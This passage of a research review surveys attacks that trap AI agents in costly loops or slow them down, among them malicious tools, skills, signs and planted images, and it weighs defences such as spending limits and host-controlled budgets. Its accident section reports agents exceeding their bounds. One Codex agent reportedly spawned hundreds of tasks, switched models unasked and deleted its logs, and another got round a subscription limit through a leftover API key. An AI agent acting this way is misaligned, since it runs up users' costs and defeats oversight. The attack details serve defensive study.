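An attacker can start a loop using an image that contains plain text, without access to the model's weights. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) include an infinite loop among the nine attacks on web agents in *Mind the Web*. They built a travel website where visitors could post comments and images, then asked agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. In the loop attack, an image contained instructions to keep refreshing the page until missing content appeared, which it never did. The agent, OpenOperator,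 refreshed the page for several minutes and then crashed.

This is the most direct demonstration of an image causing a loop, but it is a single documented case with no count of steps, tokens or money. The paper also reports success rates of 90% to 100% for denial-of-service attacks on another agent, Browser Use, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Those rates don't measure how often images cause loops, because the category can also include attacks that make an agent give up early, and the paper doesn't say that the trials used images.

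None of these papers measures an image causing a costly loop from start to finish. Such a test would run the same task with and without the image and compare the agent's steps, tokens, and bills. The result would depend heavily on how the agent handles old screenshots. In a hypothetical example, an agent refreshes a page every 5 seconds for 5 minutes, or 60 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of context, each screenshot adds 1,000, and it writes 100 tokens at each step. At the prices used earlier, the loop would cost about $12 if the agent kept every screenshot and about $3 if it kept its context at 10,000 tokens. The model's output would account for only 15 cents of either total, so limiting its reasoning would save little. Discounts for input the server has already processed could reduce the bill considerably.

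Shapira and colleagues suggest blocking repeated actions and limiting how many actions an agent may take per task. They point out that slight variations could get past a check for repetition, and that both measures can interrupt legitimate work. Repeated actions can be legitimate, as when a person refreshes a delayed page several times.

### When the delay is the harm

When a robot runs a model on its own hardware, extra tokens don't add to a bill, but they delay decisions, and a late decision may be useless or dangerous. Han and colleagues studied this with models acting as driving assistants. The developer's prompt asked for a one-sentence decision based on the camera image. The attacker could only put a readable sign in view of the camera.

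Their search built signs from parts such as a calculation, a moral dilemma, a request to write out a procedure and an instruction to explain before deciding. To save time, the program scored most signs using only the opening words of the reply. Words typical of long answers, such as those announcing an analysis, raised the score. The scores matched the real delays well, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect.

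Han and colleagues prepared the signs on Gemma 3 and tested the best four on 3,000 new road photographs:

| Model | Reasons before answering? | Slowdown across the four signs |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | Yes | 1.15 to 2.24 times |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 1.81 to 3.11 times |
| Gemma 3 | No | 2.25 to 6.96 times |

The signs worked best on the model that the search had used, even though it has no reasoning stage. The results varied a lot from one photograph to another. In the smaller comparison on 100 photographs, the main sign slowed Gemma 3 by a factor of 16.75 and Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.5, each more than twice its result in the larger test. A few very long replies may have raised those averages. Unrelated writing had almost no effect on any model.

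In one example, the model wrote 115 tokens in 8.2 seconds with an unrelated sign. With the main attack sign, it wrote 714 tokens in 47.7 seconds, because its reasoning kept returning to a child whom the sign mentioned but the photograph didn't show. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds and about 660 metres in 47.7 seconds, so even the normal response would be far too slow for emergency braking. A model this slow could only help with decisions that can wait, such as choosing a route around an obstruction.

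The signs also worked in print. Han and colleagues printed one on A3 paper and mounted it in an office, about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle. Kimi-VL took 4.74 times as long as without the sign, while Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 took about twice as long. The vehicle was stationary, and they did not measure whether the delay would have caused an accident. Movement, distance, glare and other signs could make the writing harder to read outdoors.

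The attack may also change the model's decision. A simpler sign from an early stage of the search led one model to discuss an ethical dilemma and answer that the vehicle should swerve, whereas its answer with an unrelated sign was to continue through the junction. Han and colleagues count an attack as successful if it causes enough delay, whatever the final answer, so the attacks they count as successful may also include wrong driving decisions.

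Han and colleagues recommend strict limits on time and tokens, with a simpler policy or a smaller model taking over when the main model is about to exceed them. A deadline is less of a drawback for a vehicle than for a chatbot, since even a perfect driving decision is useless if it arrives too late. An attacker could still use a sign to force the vehicle onto its simpler policy, so that policy must be safe at any moment and for as long as the sign is in view.

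TacitVLA, a model for controlling robots, acts without waiting for its current reasoning to finish, so a longer trace needn't delay the next movement. It could still delay new conclusions, leaving the robot to act on reasoning about a scene that has since changed. On an empty road that might not matter for several seconds, but it would matter almost immediately if a pedestrian stepped out.

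## Tool replies that keep an agent working

An agent finishes a task when it writes a reply that contains no tool call, so an attacker can keep it working by always giving it a reason to make one more call. A tool that keeps reporting unfinished work may be enough, even without a hard puzzle.

Four things can sustain such a loop. A tool can report false progress, so that the agent appears to be partway through a procedure. It can return errors, so that the agent corrects its request and tries again. It can leave text in the agent's context, which increases the computation needed for every later step and may keep influencing the agent. When several agents work together, they can also keep one another busy with messages. Many attacks combine two or more of these. Agents also fall into loops by accident.

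*Breaking Agents* (2024) describes an early attack of this kind, in which the attacker's input made agents repeat actions or take irrelevant ones. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user's task often failed as a result. A failed task gives the user a reason to investigate, so most later attacks let the agent finish the task.

### What each extra step costs

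A service normally limits each response to M output tokens, so ReasoningBomb and other attacks on a single response can't make a model generate more than that. An agent that takes n steps writes n responses, which raises the limit to nM. Zhou and colleagues set M to 16,384 in their tests, so the limit for six tool calls was about 98,000 tokens.

Input grows faster because the agent processes its whole context again at every step. A tool result from step 2 is part of the input at step 3 and every later step. If the context starts at P tokens and each step adds T more, the total input over n steps is nP + Tn(n − 1)/2, a formula that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give in *Persistent Billable State*. In a long run the second term dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square of n.

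Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of context, each step adds 3,000, and the agent processes the full context at every step. Over 10 steps it processes 20,000 + 135,000 = 155,000 input tokens. Over 20 steps it processes 40,000 + 570,000 = 610,000, almost four times as many.

Discounts for cached input, which the server has already processed, soften this. Zhang and colleagues list cached input at half the normal price on one Groq model and at a tenth on one of Mistral's. Applied to the illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, those discounts have this effect:

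| | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 155,000 | 610,000 |
| New tokens among them | 29,000 | 59,000 |
| Cost without a discount | $0.78 | $3.05 |
| Cost with cached input at half price | $0.46 | $1.67 |
| Cost with cached input at a tenth of the price | $0.21 | $0.57 |

Even with the larger discount, doubling the number of steps raises the cost 2.7-fold, because the cached input still grows with the square of the number of steps. The table also assumes that the server finds everything except the newest text in its cache. In 20 sessions on each service, Zhang and colleagues found 57.9% of the input in the cache on Mistral but only 2.0% on Groq, so the discounts cut the bill by 50.2% on Mistral and 0.9% on Groq. Once the context reaches the model's maximum length, the cost grows more slowly because the agent's program has to cut or summarise the context.

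### A tool that delays its result

Zhou and colleagues attacked agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools that other people run. Their attacker runs a tool server, or impersonates a genuine one, but can't change the agent, its model or the user's request. The attack begins only when the agent chooses the tool for an ordinary task.

1. The agent calls the tool as usual.
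2. The server withholds the result and replies that the procedure has further stages. It also requires each call to include a long piece of filler text, which the model has to write.
3. If the model shortens the filler, the server reports an error and asks for the same stage again.
4. After a set number of stages, the server returns the genuine result, and the agent answers the user.

False progress and repeated errors therefore keep the loop going, and nearly all of the extra output is filler. A search program refined the wording of the server's messages by making one small edit at a time and testing the result. It looked first for wording that kept the agent making calls, then for wording that made each call longer.

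The tests covered six models and two collections of tool-use tasks, with 261 requests from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL. These are the average output tokens per request:

| Model | ToolBench, normal | ToolBench, attacked | Factor | BFCL, normal | BFCL, attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
| Qwen3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |
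| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 65.5 | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |

The paper's headline 658-fold increase is for Mistral Large on BFCL, where the model normally wrote only 87 tokens. Its output under attack there was smaller than any other model's on either benchmark. Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, but its increase was only 95-fold because it normally wrote 950 tokens. The attacked outputs differ by a factor of 1.6 and the normal outputs by a factor of 15, so the baselines account for most of the variation in the reported increases. Codex normally wrote 2,657 output tokens on OverThink's coding tasks, and an extra 57,168 tokens, the amount the attack added for Mistral Large, would be about a 23-fold increase.

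The length of the attacked outputs also depends on limits that the researchers chose. The attack could use up to six tool calls, and average output lengths were 58% to 92% of the 98,000-token ceiling. A higher limit on either calls or tokens would probably have produced larger factors. At the illustrative price of $25 per million output tokens, each attacked request would cost $1.43 to $2.26 on average in output alone.

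An attacker could get much of this effect without the search program. A version the researchers wrote by hand drew 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, and the search raised that by a factor of 1.2 to 2.1. The search made a bigger difference to reliability, raising the share of ToolBench requests in which Qwen3-32B both looped and answered correctly from 51% to 81%.

Zhou and colleagues describe task success as high. Without an attack, the models answered 84% to 100% of the requests correctly. Under attack, 76% to 96% of requests led to both a loop and a correct answer. The difference was 2 percentage points for Llama 3.3 on ToolBench and 19 points for Llama-DeepSeek on BFCL. The figures under attack exclude any correct answers from runs in which the loop failed, so task success may have fallen less than these differences suggest.

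The attack also increased the load on the server, which had eight H200 GPUs and handled 25 requests at a time. Energy use rose about 100- to 560-fold. For Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, it rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. The key-value cache normally took up less than 1% of the memory available for it, but under attack it peaked at between 35% and 74%. A harmless workload running on the same server lost between 35% and 66% of its speed, so the attack would also have slowed the service for customers who never used the malicious tool.

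These experiments all ran in a simulator, a modified version of the open-source program Qwen-Agent that returned prepared tool results. Each task needed a single tool. An agent in everyday use has more tools and may find an easier way to produce the filler than writing it out.

### The same method in a working agent

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Clawdrain*. They built a malicious skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and ran it in a complete installation with paid access to three commercial models. Like Zhou and colleagues' server, the skill requires several stages of supposed verification, with filler at each, before it returns a harmless result.

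The agents had access to a command line, and the filler was predictable enough for a short program to generate. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote such a program early on. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some of the filler itself before it switched to a program. Output therefore stayed small, and most of the cost came from rereading the context. These are the results for the strongest of three versions of the attack:

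| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Factor | Output tokens, attacked | Cost, normal and attacked | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | 1,273 | $0.02, $0.29 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | 3,667 | $0.008, $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | 5,333 | $0.19, $1.01 | No |

Gemini's factor is the largest partly because its normal request was so small. The attack added more tokens to Claude's run, about 250,000 compared with Gemini's 205,000. Claude's context filled up, and the agent's program had to replace it with a summary. The run then failed to return the expected result, so the user would have paid about a dollar for nothing. (Zhang and colleagues quote a six- to sevenfold increase for Clawdrain, which comes from an earlier version of the paper.)

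Demanding more filler made little difference once a model had written a program to produce it. DeepSeek used about 150,000 input tokens with each of the three versions of the attack, although the strongest demanded far more filler than the weakest. Dong and colleagues also tried a version that required a new value from the previous reply at each stage, so the agent couldn't send the same text twice. DeepSeek read the new value and updated its program.

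The dollar figures are upper bounds, because Dong and colleagues priced all input at the full rate. About 91% of Gemini's input in the attacked run came from the cache. If cached input cost a tenth as much, the attacked request would cost about 6 cents rather than 29. The normal request would also be cheaper, so the ratio between their costs would fall only from 15 to 11.

In the simulator, models wrote more than 57,000 tokens per request, while under a similar attack in OpenClaw, a working agent, they wrote at most about 5,300. The two tests also used different models and amounts of filler, so the command line may not explain the whole gap. For an agent that can write programs, though, the growth in input is probably a better guide to the cost than the 658-fold growth in output.

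### Between 1.3-fold and 14,293-fold

*Persistent Billable State* focuses on attacks that make an agent's context grow. The attacker controls what one approved tool returns. Each reply is on topic but padded, and usually includes a suggestion to make another call. Across 243 runs on six model families, the largest increase was 14,293-fold, on Mistral Large.

Zhang and colleagues calculate this factor by dividing the total input in a session by the input of its first call. That first call was very short because each session began with a request of 2 to 10 tokens. Ordinary sessions also have factors well above 1, with medians between 24 and 55 for five of the six families. Mistral Large's median was 24, so the factor for the most extreme attacked run was about 600 times that of a typical ordinary session.

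The increase was far smaller in the paper's second comparison, where normal and attacked sessions both had four turns and four tool calls. The simplest form of the attack raised the cost only 1.25-fold on Groq and 1.31-fold on Mistral. Because the attack couldn't add steps, this increase came only from the padding, so most of the harm in the larger figure comes from keeping the agent going. Llama 3.3 ended all nine of its runs under the simplest attack within two turns, and its median factor was 40, slightly below the 42 of its normal sessions.

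The 69 attacked sessions with a listed price cost 82 cents on average, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The nine normal sessions with a price averaged 1.4 cents, and none cost more than 2.5 cents.

An agent's program can replace old tool results with short factual summaries, which seems better than deleting them or keeping them in full. Zhang and colleagues compared the three policies with two providers, using summaries that needed no further model call. Each provider was tested on 12 tasks with padded results and 12 that depended on earlier results. On the padded tasks, keeping results in full cost 21% to 36% more than either alternative. On the tasks that depended on earlier results, deletion let only 2 succeed with each provider, while summaries let 10 succeed with one and 11 with the other. However, summaries don't stop a tool from returning a request for another call.

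### Requests that make the agent do more

In *Sponge Tool Attack*, Li and Wang (2026) assume an attacker who controls only the wording of the request. Their program rewrites a question to make the agent use more tools while keeping nearly the same meaning. One language model rewrites a few sample questions, a second criticises the results, and a third turns the successful rewrites into general strategies. The program then applies one of these strategies to each new question.

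On 1,775 questions, the agents made 0.9 to 3.6 extra tool calls on average, depending on the model and the limit on calls. Accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points. The extra calls came mostly in the middle and late stages, often because the agent switched between similar tools such as two search engines. Some runs grew much more than the average. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of questions on which the agent reached its limit of 15 calls rose by 27 percentage points.

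An extra tool call can be expensive if it starts a large web search or runs another model. But an attacker with an account could just ask more questions, so causing a few extra calls per question gives little advantage unless the service limits the number of requests.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls both the request and a tool. The attacker is a customer of a business software company that sells its agent by flat subscription, so the company pays for the computing. In one test, the agent has to create a channel for a team and post a message in it. The attacker adds a tool that checks whether the staff directory is up to date, and asks the agent to confirm that it is before finishing. The tool's replies are accurate, but other changes keep arriving, so the directory is never up to date and the agent keeps checking.

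Neither part causes the loop alone. Yu and colleagues varied the conditions for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, with a limit of 40 turns:

| Condition | Median tool calls |
|---|---|
| Original request, with the extra tool available | 4 |
| Altered request, without the extra tool | 7 |
| Both, with the directory already up to date | 5 |
| Both, with updates that stop after ten | 37 |
| Both, with continuing updates | 40 |
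| Both, with a tool that checks only the updates waiting at the first call | 22 |

The last row suggests a fix that would also help honest tools, which is to report only on the updates that were waiting when the agent first asked. The agent can then eventually finish. If the tool instead reports on whatever is waiting at each check, new updates in a busy system may keep the agent from ever finishing.

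As with other forms of drift, the size of the reported increase depends on the turn limit. Qwen normally made 4 or 5 calls on the channel task, but under attack it made 40 when the limit was 40 turns and 200 when it was 200. The largest increase was on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, where Claude Sonnet 5 went from 29 requests to about 2,720, a factor of 94. On Toolathlon, another benchmark, requests rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.7 for all four models. Token use rose by a median factor of 8.7 in the tests where the researchers compared it.

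All runs passed the checks for the original task, but those checks don't cover the confirmation the attacker added. The researchers also chose the tasks and simulated the continuing updates. A real attacker would need a system that stays busy long enough, or would have to keep one busy.

*OTora*, the attack on web-browsing agents described earlier, lengthens each step. The attacker's page contains a laborious problem and an instruction that remains in the agent's context, so one visit affects the reasoning at every later step. On shopping tasks, an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B took 325 seconds instead of 30 and wrote 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, while its accuracy stayed at about 95%.

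Those figures apply after the agent has opened the attacker's page. When the attacker had no access to the model's internals, the planted text got agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash to open the page in only 39% to 58% of attempts. The GPT-3.5 agent then took up the problem in 73% to 82% of cases, so even on shopping tasks the whole attack would work a little less than half the time. *OTora* counts only the reasoning an agent writes in its visible steps, and its black-box tests used models that are now old.

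The six attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What grows | Does the user's task succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server (Zhou and colleagues) | A tool's descriptions and replies | Output, 65.5- to 658-fold | Usually |
| Clawdrain (Dong and colleagues) | A skill and its script | Input, 2.7- to 16.4-fold | Yes, except in Claude's strongest test |
| Padded replies (Zhang and colleagues) | An approved tool's replies | Input, up to 14,293 times the first call | Sometimes, but a spending limit may stop it first |
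| Sponge Tool Attack (Li and Wang) | The wording of the request | Tool calls, by 0.9 to 3.6 on average | Almost as often as before |
| OverServe (Yu and colleagues) | The request and one tool | Calls or requests, 1.4- to 94-fold | Yes |
| *OTora* | Planted text and a web page | Visible reasoning, about 5- to 11-fold | Yes |

The factors in the third column have different baselines and count different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Yu and colleagues compared a few attacks directly on two tasks, with a limit of 40 turns. Sponge Tool Attack raised the number of calls less than twofold, and OverServe raised it 7- to 10-fold. LoopTrap, which manipulates an agent's judgement of when it has finished, matched OverServe's tenfold increase on one task. It did so whether or not any updates were waiting, and both of its tools failed the researchers' code review.

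### Loops between agents and work for the attacker

Some systems divide a task among several agents that message one another. *CORBA* (2025) describes a malicious message that spreads through such a team. Each agent that receives it keeps producing useless instructions and passes the message to a neighbouring agent. After a finite number of steps, every agent that messages can reach from the first one is blocked. This is a denial of service, and the user will notice it because the team stops doing useful work.

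Suppose six agents are connected in a line, each can write one response per step, and the message moves to the next agent at each step. After 20 steps, the first agent has written 20 useless responses, the second 19, and the sixth 15, for a total of 105. A single agent in a loop would have written 20. A step limit for each agent would still let the waste grow with the size of the team, so the limit has to cover the whole task. The spread also depends on which agents can write to which others, and an agent that only sends results would be unaffected.

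Unlike the attacks described so far, LeechHijack (2025) lets the attacker benefit from the computing itself. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes it as adding the attacker's own work to an agent's reasoning loop while the agent's output still looks normal. According to *Persistent Billable State*, the extra work arrives through an MCP tool that alters its replies to legitimate calls.

An attacker who only wants to cause a loss benefits from the largest possible bill, but one who wants free computing benefits from staying unnoticed for months. If a popular tool added a job of 5,000 output tokens to each of 10,000 tasks, the attacker would get 50 million tokens of work, and the victims would pay about $1,250 in total at the illustrative price, or 12.5 cents per task. Looking for a high amplification factor would be a poor way to detect such an attack. Checking the agent's requests to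 the tool might work better, because they would presumably have to carry the finished work back to the attacker.

### Visible calls that look legitimate

An agent loop leaves more evidence than a long stretch of hidden reasoning, which the developer may see only as a token count. With an ordinary external tool, the program running the agent carries out each call and can record the request, the reply and the time. It can also stop the agent between steps.

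The agent's user may still see none of this. Dong and colleagues point out that a chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may replace them with brief progress messages. A skill that runs on a schedule may show nothing until someone reads the logs or the bill. In one successful Gemini run, their attack added nine model calls, six calls to the malicious script and 56 seconds.

Automatic monitors have trouble detecting these loops because each call has a plausible purpose. Many genuine services require several stages of verification, and a careful agent often checks whether a slow job has finished. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour for anything suspicious, and gave complete records of the runs to two safety programs, Qwen-Guard and Llama Guard. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the tool-server loops, although they often caught OverThink's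 decoy problems in the same tests. The decoys were unrelated to the task, while the filler looked like part of the tool's procedure.

Inspecting the tools in advance did little better against OverServe. Five scanning methods flagged none of its 22 tools, and two research detectors flagged one and three of them. A further check for status reports that might never reach a final state flagged six. A tool that truthfully reports unfinished work contains no malicious code, and its reviewer doesn't see the request that will cause the loop.

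Numerical limits on an agent's run are more reliable than judging each call, but they can interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested limits on the size of the context, its growth from one step to the next, the number of tool calls and the total cost. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that the researchers replayed. Sudden context growth was usually the first sign of an attack, and the growth check wrongly flagged only 2 of 1,050 normal runs. That check would probably miss a tool like OverServe's, whose replies are short. A limit on calls would catch that tool, but at the researchers' middle setting it also interrupted all 60 normal tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps.

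The researchers had more success with a budget that depended on progress. The agent could spend 10 cents on each task at first, and up to 16 once its program had confirmed certain milestones, regardless of what the model or the tools reported. Of 24 normal tasks, 22 succeeded, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of 10 cents. They didn't test a fixed limit of 16 cents, which might have done as well. The 10-cent limit also did worse when its run came first, perhaps because less of the input was cached.

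Milestones separate useful calls from useless ones only if someone can define them in advance. In OverServe's channel task, a program could end the run once it confirmed that the channel and the message existed, which would avoid most of the 200 calls. But it would also end the run too early for a customer who needed to know that the directory was up to date.

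## Runaway agents in real use and limits on spending

Agents also get stuck in loops when nobody is attacking them. In 2026, companies and developers described several such accidents, which cost from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. The causes, such as a tool that keeps failing or a job that never seems finished, resemble the attacks already described.

### Accidents

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a global financial-services company used to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted empty value and called a tool to format the record. The tool failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record by other means. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the company's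 billing databases.

The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the report for the security press. Churchill says that nobody attacked the agent. This fits the known facts, but Churchill doesn't list it among the details that come from Mandiant's report.

The bill works out at about $3.30 a call, and the agent made more than four calls a second. At the illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens used earlier, $3.30 would buy about 670,000 input tokens. An agent that waits for each reply before continuing can't normally read that much four times a second, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel or went to paid services other than a language model. The agent looped at great expense, but tokens may not account for most of the $50,000.

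The evidence for a larger loss is weaker. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* that on July 10, 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check part of a product's user interface. Codex started 826 further tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and expanded the job to include security work, audits and a software release. It also deleted most of its own logs. Cross attributes this to a fault in a test version of the software and mentions no attacker.

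Cross's account is second-hand, and the $78,000 is an estimate rather than an invoice. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the token counts. The user's computer recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 tasks. At $5 per million, those alone would cost $740,000, nearly ten times the estimate for all 826 tasks. If nearly all were cached input at a tenth of the price, they would cost about $74,000, which leaves very little for the other 722 tasks. Cross also dates a pause in OpenAI's model training to September 27, a week later than OpenAI does, so the article isn't reliable in every detail.

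Token counts from a user's own machine can mislead because they may include the same text many times. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum about an agent that kept restarting, a user first reported about 9.31 billion billed tokens but later withdrew that description because 97.9% of the tokens were cached text that the agent had resent.

Agents can also use many tokens while waiting. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* analyses a small software firm's records of 3,808 Codex sessions, of which 52 (1.4%) used half of all the input tokens. In these sessions the agent had a standing goal, and its program restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. While the agent waited for a slow job, it kept checking whether the job had finished, rereading hundreds of thousands of tokens of context each time. OverServe deliberately exploits the same behaviour with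 a status tool that never reports a job as finished.

Sometimes the provider is at fault. In late June 2026, some Codex users found that a single message had used up their whole allowance. *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI found several overlapping causes. Codex was reviewing code automatically too often, splitting tasks into too many parts and retrying failed work in the background, and some of the usage figures were wrong. OpenAI reset users' allowances twice within 48 hours.

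### Criminals who run up bills

Criminals do run up large AI bills, but the documented method is theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes attackers who steal a company's credentials and run language models on its account, a practice it calls LLMjacking. Some victims have received fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and underground markets trade in the credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and that victims included banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies on three continents.

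The thief sends their own ordinary requests and wants the answers, so the victim's bill is a side effect and the theft isn't an energy-latency attack. Someone who plants a decoy problem gets no useful computing from it. That attack would suit a person who wants to hurt the victim, or a rival who wants to make a service slow and expensive, more than a criminal looking for income. LeechHijack, which makes a victim's agent do the attacker's work, would suit a thief better.

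Attackers already use some of the same routes into an agent. Mandiant describes a group, UNC6780, that manipulated coding assistants through prompt injection while stealing credentials for AI services. The malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, described earlier, were also meant to steal credentials. A group that can do this could presumably plant a laborious puzzle instead, but none of these cases involved such a puzzle or a tool built to keep an agent busy.

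The accidents show that agents on live accounts can loop for an hour or a day, and that some companies have nothing in place to stop them. They provide little evidence of how reliably an outsider could start such a loop, and none of whether anyone has tried. A lack of confirmed attacks would also be weak evidence that none had happened, since a company could easily mistake an attack that leaves answers unchanged for heavy use.

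OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, defines the weakness in a way that covers both. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications includes "unbounded consumption", in which an application lets users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. The entry lists denial of service and denial of wallet among the possible results. *AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) takes its threat model from the "Resource Overload" entry in OWASP's guide to threats against agents, which describes an attack or misuse that exhausts a system's computing, memory or service capacity.

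### Does a spending limit solve the problem?

A limit of $100 would have stopped the accounting agent after about 30 calls. Churchill recommends checking such a limit before every paid action, then halting the agent and alerting a person if it has reached the limit. A billing dashboard would not have helped, because it reports money the agent has already spent.

This is a serious objection to treating inflated computing as a major threat. No planted puzzle or dishonest tool can make a company pay more than a limit that really holds. But companies and providers can set limits at several levels, and each leaves something open:

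| Type of limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per response | Reasoning and answer in one model call | The number of calls, and the input to each |
| Per step | What an agent reads and writes in one cycle | The number of steps |
| Per task | All the steps of one job | The number of jobs, including any sub-agents that the limit doesn't cover |
| Per account | Total spending over a day or month | Which jobs use up the money, and what happens to the rest |
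| Reasoning effort | Nothing firmly | Length still depends on the input |

An agent limited to 16,000 tokens per response and 100 model calls per task can still write 1.6 million tokens, which would cost $40 at the illustrative price of $25 per million. A deadline may stop it sooner. At 100 tokens a second, an agent can write only 210,000 tokens in 35 minutes, or about $5 worth, unless it runs several model calls at once.

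Per-step limits help against oversized tool results because the agent's program can shorten or reject a result before the model reads it. A malicious tool can get around these limits by spreading the same text over more steps.

A limit per task works only if it covers everything the task starts. The 826 Codex tasks cost an estimated $94 each on average. A $100 limit on each would have allowed up to $82,600 in total, more than the estimated loss. According to *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (2026), a commentator's blog post, Codex's sub-agents used to call the model independently, and nothing tracked their total usage. A test version from summer 2026 gives them one shared budget. It reminds the agent as the budget runs down and ends the turn when the budget is used up.

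An account limit covers all of these cases in principle, but the provider has to enforce it. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, another post on OpenAI's forum, describes a Codex session that used up its user's subscription allowance. The session had instructions to continue until its work was complete, so it wrote scripts that sent the remaining work to the provider's paid API, using a key the user had left accessible. It spent about $453 in a day. The user's account had a monthly limit of $600, but the July bill came to $812.47. The user concluded that the limit had acted as an alert rather than a cut-off.

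The amounts in the post are consistent with one another. The user's billing record lists 56.3 million input tokens and 5.9 million output tokens on GPT-5.5, which would cost about $459 at the list prices given earlier. No attacker was involved here either. The agent found a way around one limit, and a second limit failed to stop it. None of the calls appeared in Codex's request log, because the scripts made them.

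Reasoning-effort settings guide how thoroughly a model works but don't cap how much it writes, which also depends on the input. In the OverThink tests, a decoy raised o1's reasoning about 14-fold even at low effort. A setting can also change how many agents work on a task. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026), from the same blog, estimates that a standard Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, while one at the highest setting starts four sub-agents and uses 300,000 to 900,000. Five to ten tasks at that setting could use up an allowance that would otherwise cover 75 to 400 standard tasks.

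### When the limit stops honest work

A spending limit converts one kind of harm into another. Suppose the business from the earlier example, which pays $225 a day for 10,000 requests at $0.0225 each, sets a daily limit of $300. An attacker then plants a decoy that raises the cost of one request in ten to $0.185.

The average request now costs $0.03875, and the business reaches its limit after about 7,740 requests. If requests arrive evenly, the service stops after about 18 and a half hours and some 2,260 customers get no answer, so the limit has turned a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Without the limit, the business would have answered everyone for $387.50, which is $87.50 more than it spent.

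A higher limit would keep the service running but would also let an attacker waste more. The right level depends on the cost of legitimate work, which varies widely. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a three-person team that ran about 100 Codex agents. Its bill for one month was $1,305,088, which OpenAI paid as a research expense. If the agents spent evenly, each cost about $435 a day, close to the $453 cost of the runaway session, so no one could tell the deliberate spending from the accident by the amount alone.

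Legitimate spending also changes quickly. Cross reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI tokens rose from about $162 in July 2026 to more than $600 in mid-August. A daily limit of $600, nearly four times the July median, would have interrupted more than half of the researchers by mid-August.

Stopping an agent can also waste the money already spent on its task, which is most of the total cost if the task was nearly finished. A person can raise the limit and let the agent continue, but first has to decide whether the task is slow, stuck or under attack. *Persistent Billable State* tried to automate that decision by giving an agent more money once its program had confirmed some progress. Bounded Autonomy, from November 2026, extends the idea to every stage of a task.

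### Bounded Autonomy

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for businesses that use agents for known types of work, such as changing a flight or processing a refund. A program called the host, which the business runs and the agent can't alter, controls the money. The agent chooses how to do each part of the job, but the host decides when that part is finished and how many tokens the agent may use on it.

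1. **The host fixes the subtasks.** Before the agent starts, the host divides the job into subtasks. It specifies which tools each one may use, which subtasks must come first, and how to check that each is complete. The agent can change its plan within a subtask, but can't add new ones.
2. **The host checks the business's own records.** When the agent finishes a subtask, the host looks at the order database, for example, to see whether the refund exists. It doesn't rely on the agent or a tool to report success. It then passes a short list of facts to the next subtask instead of the whole conversation, so padded text from one subtask doesn't follow the agent into the next.
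3. **Each subtask gets one budget.** The host grants it when the subtask begins. The agent can't get another by retrying, restarting or changing its plan.
4. **A gateway counts every call.** The gateway is the part of the host through which all model and tool calls have to pass. Before each model call, it sets aside enough tokens for the input and the longest permitted output. After the call, it records what the model actually used and returns the rest to the budget. It also looks for repeated calls and errors that make no progress.
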